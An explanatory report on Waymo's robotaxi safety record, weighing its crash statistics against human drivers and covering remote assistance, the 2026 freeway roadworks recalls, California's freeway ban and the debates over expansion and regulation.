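These totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 compared with an expected 404. It did less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes, though the figures don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

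To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and traffic mileage for the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymos drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars has, so comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

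The most debatable step is a correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. The correction raises the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers make no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

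Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The researchers can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also doesn't cover freeways, which California barred the cars from using in November.

The underlying papers, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, are Waymo's own research, but they appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. Working with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25 million miles. Against recent human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But this check isn't fully independent, because three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's earlier study also worked on Waymo's benchmark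 papers.

The IIHS study is more independent. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports.

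The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, enough for roughly two crashes at the average human rate. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS's 35% figure also includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's advantage therefore appears to be greater in serious crashes than in minor ones.

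### Why deaths remain uncertain

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, a round figure that eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* repeats, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. Together those numbers give a rough national rate:

- 40,000 deaths ÷ 3.2 trillion miles = about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles
- 271.3 million miles × 1.25 ÷ 100 million = about 3.4 deaths

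Average drivers would be expected to be involved in about 3.4 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven without a human driver. A number that small can vary a lot by chance. If Waymo were as deadly as the average driver, it would have no deaths about 3% of the time, one or none about 15% of the time, and two or fewer about 34% of the time. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, and only a record with no deaths would meet that standard.

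Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, calls the company's statements that it is already saving lives "hype". He estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matches average drivers, but he assumed a much smaller fleet. Waymo would pass a billion miles around the end of 2029, about three and a half years after the June 2026 total, if it kept driving the roughly 4 million miles a week that Dolgov reported to Cheeky Pint in March. Average drivers would have about 12 or 13 deaths over that distance, enough to detect a large reduction.

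The national rate is also an imperfect comparison. It includes drunk drivers, old cars, and driving on rural roads, freeways and snow, while Waymo's record comes mostly from city streets in mild climates. The national rate is based on the number of people killed, whereas Waymo counts crashes involving its vehicles, and one crash can kill several people or involve several vehicles. Waymo advises against using a national average because local crash rates differ so much.

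The sharp fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. But this evidence is indirect, and the record is too short to rule out a rare kind of failure that kills people.

### Reimer's objections and the people behind the cars

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by a system that no longer exists (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it checks each new release separately before deployment.

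Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cumulative reduction in serious crashes was 94% at 220 million miles in March. It was 95% three months and 50 million miles later, so the newer software doesn't seem to have made the cars less safe. The record ends, however, before the Ojai van, with its new sensors, entered wide service. Dolgov says the van's software is much the same as the Jaguar's, but whether it is as safe won't be known without crash data from the van itself.

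Reimer also thinks being safer than the average human isn't enough for a company that wants to expand, and says "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". If one order of magnitude means a tenth of the crashes, Waymo meets that standard for serious injuries, at about a twentieth of the human figure, but not for injuries of all kinds, at a little under a fifth. Waymo says its safety case, not its crash comparison, is meant to define "safe enough". It also cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

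His third complaint is that people out of sight help the cars. He said "It is not autonomous driving" and that companies would earn more trust by being open about the help. Waymo had faced the same criticism in February, after a Senate hearing drew attention to its remote assistance staff in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these staff don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends them a question and can accept or reject the answer. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from a centre abroad.

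About 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so it is implausible that they were secretly driving the fleet. They advise the cars rather than control them, although a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

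The crash figures measure the cars and their human helpers together, so remote assistance doesn't invalidate them. It matters more for expansion, since a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty at the same ratio. It also raises the question of whether Waymo meets Mawakana's standard of openness. Senator Ed Markey wrote to her and Dolgov in February that companies had said little about how often remote staff step in, beyond what a few states require. In March Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the whole industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" on the subject. In its February account, Waymo gave the number of staff and the signal delays, but not how often the cars request help.

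## How do the co-CEOs decide when to expand, and what did the setbacks of 2026 show?

Mawakana and Dolgov both describe Waymo's slow early years as a choice. Dolgov told Michigan Engineering in 2025 that the company had taken a "very deliberate approach to development and deployment". He avoids predicting when cars will drive themselves anywhere in any weather, because he thinks the hard part is becoming confident that they can handle every situation. Mawakana talks more about public consent. She told Sixth Street that Waymo has to "earn the right to be on these roads" and can never promise a community zero risk.

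By 2026 Mawakana was arguing for faster expansion. In the May interview at Stanford that McDowell published, she said Waymo had been cautious and had "metered our scale and rollouts", but she thought its safety results had shifted the question from what is safe enough to "whether or not saving lives is urgent". Her argument depends on Waymo's crash record holding up in new places and on new kinds of road, which its freeway driving tested in 2026.

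Expansion had also become easier. Waymo sent its first cars to Tokyo in early 2025 and to London late that year. Traffic drives on the left in both cities, so much of what Waymo learned in Tokyo applied in London. Mawakana said London took much less time. Half of Waymo's first 20 million driverless rides took place within seven months, according to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a podcast recording of a talk he gave to investors.

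Mawakana told the Stanford audience that Waymo's work isn't about "how many flags you can plant before everyone else". Three months earlier, though, she had publicly predicted a million rides a week by the end of the year. That goal gave the company a deadline, but no public evidence shows that it influenced a safety decision.

At Stanford, Mawakana named two obstacles to expansion, technology and regulation, which delay it in different cities. Waymo is still at an early stage in handling heavy snow. Elsewhere, she said, the technology would be good enough, but regulators in many cities aren't ready. In February 2026, for instance, Waymo had a permit to test in New York City with a human operator, but no rules there allowed a fully driverless service, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

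### From the first map to open service

Waymo starts work in a city long before it offers rides. Mawakana told Sixth Street that the company first looks for local groups that care about road safety or access to transport, and trains police and firefighters to deal with a car that has no driver. People then drive the cars around to build a three-dimensional map. This step gets shorter as the system gets better at handling unfamiliar places. Waymo then tests the cars with specialists at the wheel.

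In recent launches, Waymo has removed the specialists before inviting the public. Its employees usually ride first, then people who signed up in the app, and finally anyone. Waymo opened its Dallas service in February 2026 and carried nearly 150,000 people from its interest list before it let everyone ride.

Waymo bases the decision to remove the specialists on its own safety case and twelve readiness criteria. Once the cars are in service, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict driving, while a Safety Board decides on recalls. The company's recall reports describe what both bodies did but don't mention Mawakana or Dolgov, so it is hard to tell how involved either was in a particular decision to stop.

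### California's two permits

California also requires approval from the DMV and the CPUC. A company must tell the DMV where and in what conditions its cars are designed to drive, and the DMV grants a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company needs the DMV's approval again before expanding that territory.

The CPUC focuses on passenger safety because the DMV has already assessed the driving. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that a company must submit a passenger safety plan covering topics such as how riders identify the right car and reach staff during a trip, and what happens if someone hostile approaches. A company must revise the plan when an expansion would materially change it.

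Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's 2024 and 2025 expansions within six to eight weeks of its applications. They took 198 days to approve the next expansion, which covered more of northern and southern California and the new Ojai van. In May 2026, they asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. They approved the expansion on 14 August, and Waymo launched in San Diego 18 days later.

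### Freeways

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The service later covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians, but when crews close a lane for repairs, people work on foot beside fast traffic.

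The trouble began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard. Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

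On 8 June, the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and could fix them with a software update, so customers didn't have to bring them in. The update made the cars better at recognising roadworks, ranked roadworks above other freeway hazards, and slowed a car if it detected that it might already be in them. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks.

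The construction-zone recall was Waymo's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The first followed a flood in San Antonio that swept away a Waymo. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Asked about the flood case at Stanford, Mawakana said "we have to own those" and stressed that Waymo itself had decided on the recall.

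All the affected cars had the roadworks update by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dates the return to late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) lists Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as the cities where service resumed.

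It happened again about three months later, on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detected that it might be in roadworks, so the update may not have covered this case.

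On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It can also still carry passengers on ordinary streets. In August 2023, during Cruise's troubles, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

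Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. To get the California order lifted, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The DMV has not announced a pass mark or a timetable, and by late November there was no public sign that it had lifted the order.

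### School buses and a school zone

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would stop or slow for a bus and then drive on too soon. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Afterwards, a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

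Getting out of a bus's way and waiting for a bus are both sensible rules, but the software prioritized the wrong one. Similarly, the roadworks failures in May happened partly because the software could prioritize avoiding another hazard over staying out of a closed lane. A software release can change which rule takes priority, so faults like these can appear on roads that a car has driven safely for months.

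Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and installed a fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. By the time it recalled 3,067 cars, all of them had the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the fix, so it doesn't prove that the fix failed.

On 23 January 2026, after the fix, the NTSB, which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, announced an investigation into the Austin school-bus cases. In February, Mawakana said that Waymo had "already addressed this situation with a software release", but that the release wasn't a total fix because every encounter with a bus is different. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of illegal passes per bus encountered before and after 17 November, which one would need to judge how much the release helped.

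Also in January, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child and braked from 17 miles per hour to about 6 before the impact. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the car hit the child with about an eighth of the energy it had before braking. Mawakana said the company had determined that a human driver "would not have been able to perform as our superhuman driver performed".

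That may well be true of the braking, but it doesn't settle whether 17 miles per hour was a suitable speed there, since a careful human driver who expects children to run out might go slower. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, which were still under way in summer 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

### Is Waymo expanding faster than it can drive safely?

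The case against Waymo is that its failures recurred. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had tried to fix the roadworks problem twice, after the April entries and again in June. Meanwhile, it was adding cities, territory and a new vehicle.

The April and May failures had different immediate causes. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. Waymo has not published the cause of the Burlingame entry. It would be worse if the June update failed on the kind of closure it was written for than if the cars met a new kind. Either way, Waymo wrongly judged that its cars were ready to return to freeways, which counts against its process for deciding when a fix is good enough as well as against the software.

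A Waymo spokesperson told Potter that the incidents were "largely isolated", and the company stressed that the Route 101 entry caused no injuries or collisions. The lack of injuries matters, but "isolated" is a poor description of three cars entering the same closure after thirteen similar entries in the spring.

Waymo's better point is that it stopped more widely than California ordered, giving up freeway rides in three other areas to "evaluate our performance". This fits Mawakana's statement that the company pauses when it sees a reason to reconsider its plans. But in November the state acted first, six days after the closure, whereas in May Waymo's own committee had acted the day after the Bay Area entries.

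The remaining defence is that delay costs lives, as Mawakana's remark about urgency implies. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of that cost:

- Average drivers would have about 58 serious-injury crashes in the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by June, or about 1.3 in 6 million miles, the fleet's weekly distance in late November.
- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. If that holds elsewhere, and every ride replaces a trip in an ordinary car, Waymo replaces about 3 million miles of human driving a week.
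- On those assumptions, it prevents roughly one serious-injury crash every two weeks.

Taking every Waymo off the road would therefore do real harm. But the DMV's order leaves the cars on the ordinary streets where Waymo has shown that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways, so it can't show that keeping the cars off them leads to any deaths.

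Waymo can have a low crash rate and still handle roadworks badly. Crash statistics don't count a car that drives through a closed work zone and hits nobody. Cars also enter roadworks so rarely, compared with the distance they drive, that even a bad outcome would barely change the average. If one of the spring entries had seriously injured a worker, and the statistics had included freeways, Waymo would have had about 4 serious-injury crashes instead of about 3, against the 58 expected of human drivers. Its advantage would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

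If one person misreads a row of cones, you learn little about the next driver, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so seven of them made the same mistake in one day. More cars mean more chances for a fault to occur before Waymo finds it, although a successful fix also reaches the whole fleet within days or weeks. A regulator can't tell from an average crash rate whether a particular fix has worked. To judge that, the DMV needs to know how often the cars encounter roadworks and how often they enter them.

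### Cities, unions and national rules

Waymo generally prefers a higher level of government to decide. When it applied to expand in California, San Diego's public transit agency protested to the CPUC. The agency feared that stalled Waymos would block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted to protect taxis and argued that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. An advisory committee for the taxi trade asked the CPUC to refuse permission.

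Waymo replied that the CPUC had already rejected a local veto, which would create a patchwork of rules. CPUC staff agreed that the protests were out of order. They referred road safety questions to the DMV and local control questions to a separate rulemaking. So the city's transit agency could explain its objections in a protest but couldn't get a ruling on them that way.

Waymo also had far more written support. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in its favour, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Mawakana started recruiting allies like these in her early years at the company. The state's new rules do give local officials one power of their own, which is to use geofencing, a virtual boundary, to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

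Labour opposition has so far focused on trucks. The Teamsters (2026), a union representing many drivers, sued the DMV over rules that allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks. Waymo has left trucking, but Peter Finn of Teamsters California cited its record, saying that "every day brings new evidence" of danger from its robotaxis.

Mawakana accepts that some driving jobs will disappear. She said at Stanford that demand for rides in San Francisco grew 7% in Waymo's first year there and that wages for taxi and limousine drivers grew 14%. She also said it was too early to measure job losses. Her figures don't show that Waymo caused the growth, and some of it could have come from the city's recovery from the pandemic.

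Waymo wants a single national standard for driverless cars, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, argued for one before a Senate committee in February 2026. Mawakana told Sixth Street that the company is "pushing for it" and that other countries will advance while the parties in Congress are deadlocked. She also warned Fortune (2025) in January 2025 that a national standard could bring "a race to the bottom on safety".

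Waymo itself decided on the June recall, and its cars were back on freeways within weeks. In November, a state agency stopped them by changing a state permit. If Congress overrides such permits, it will have to decide whether NHTSA should be able to bar a fleet from a particular kind of road just as quickly.
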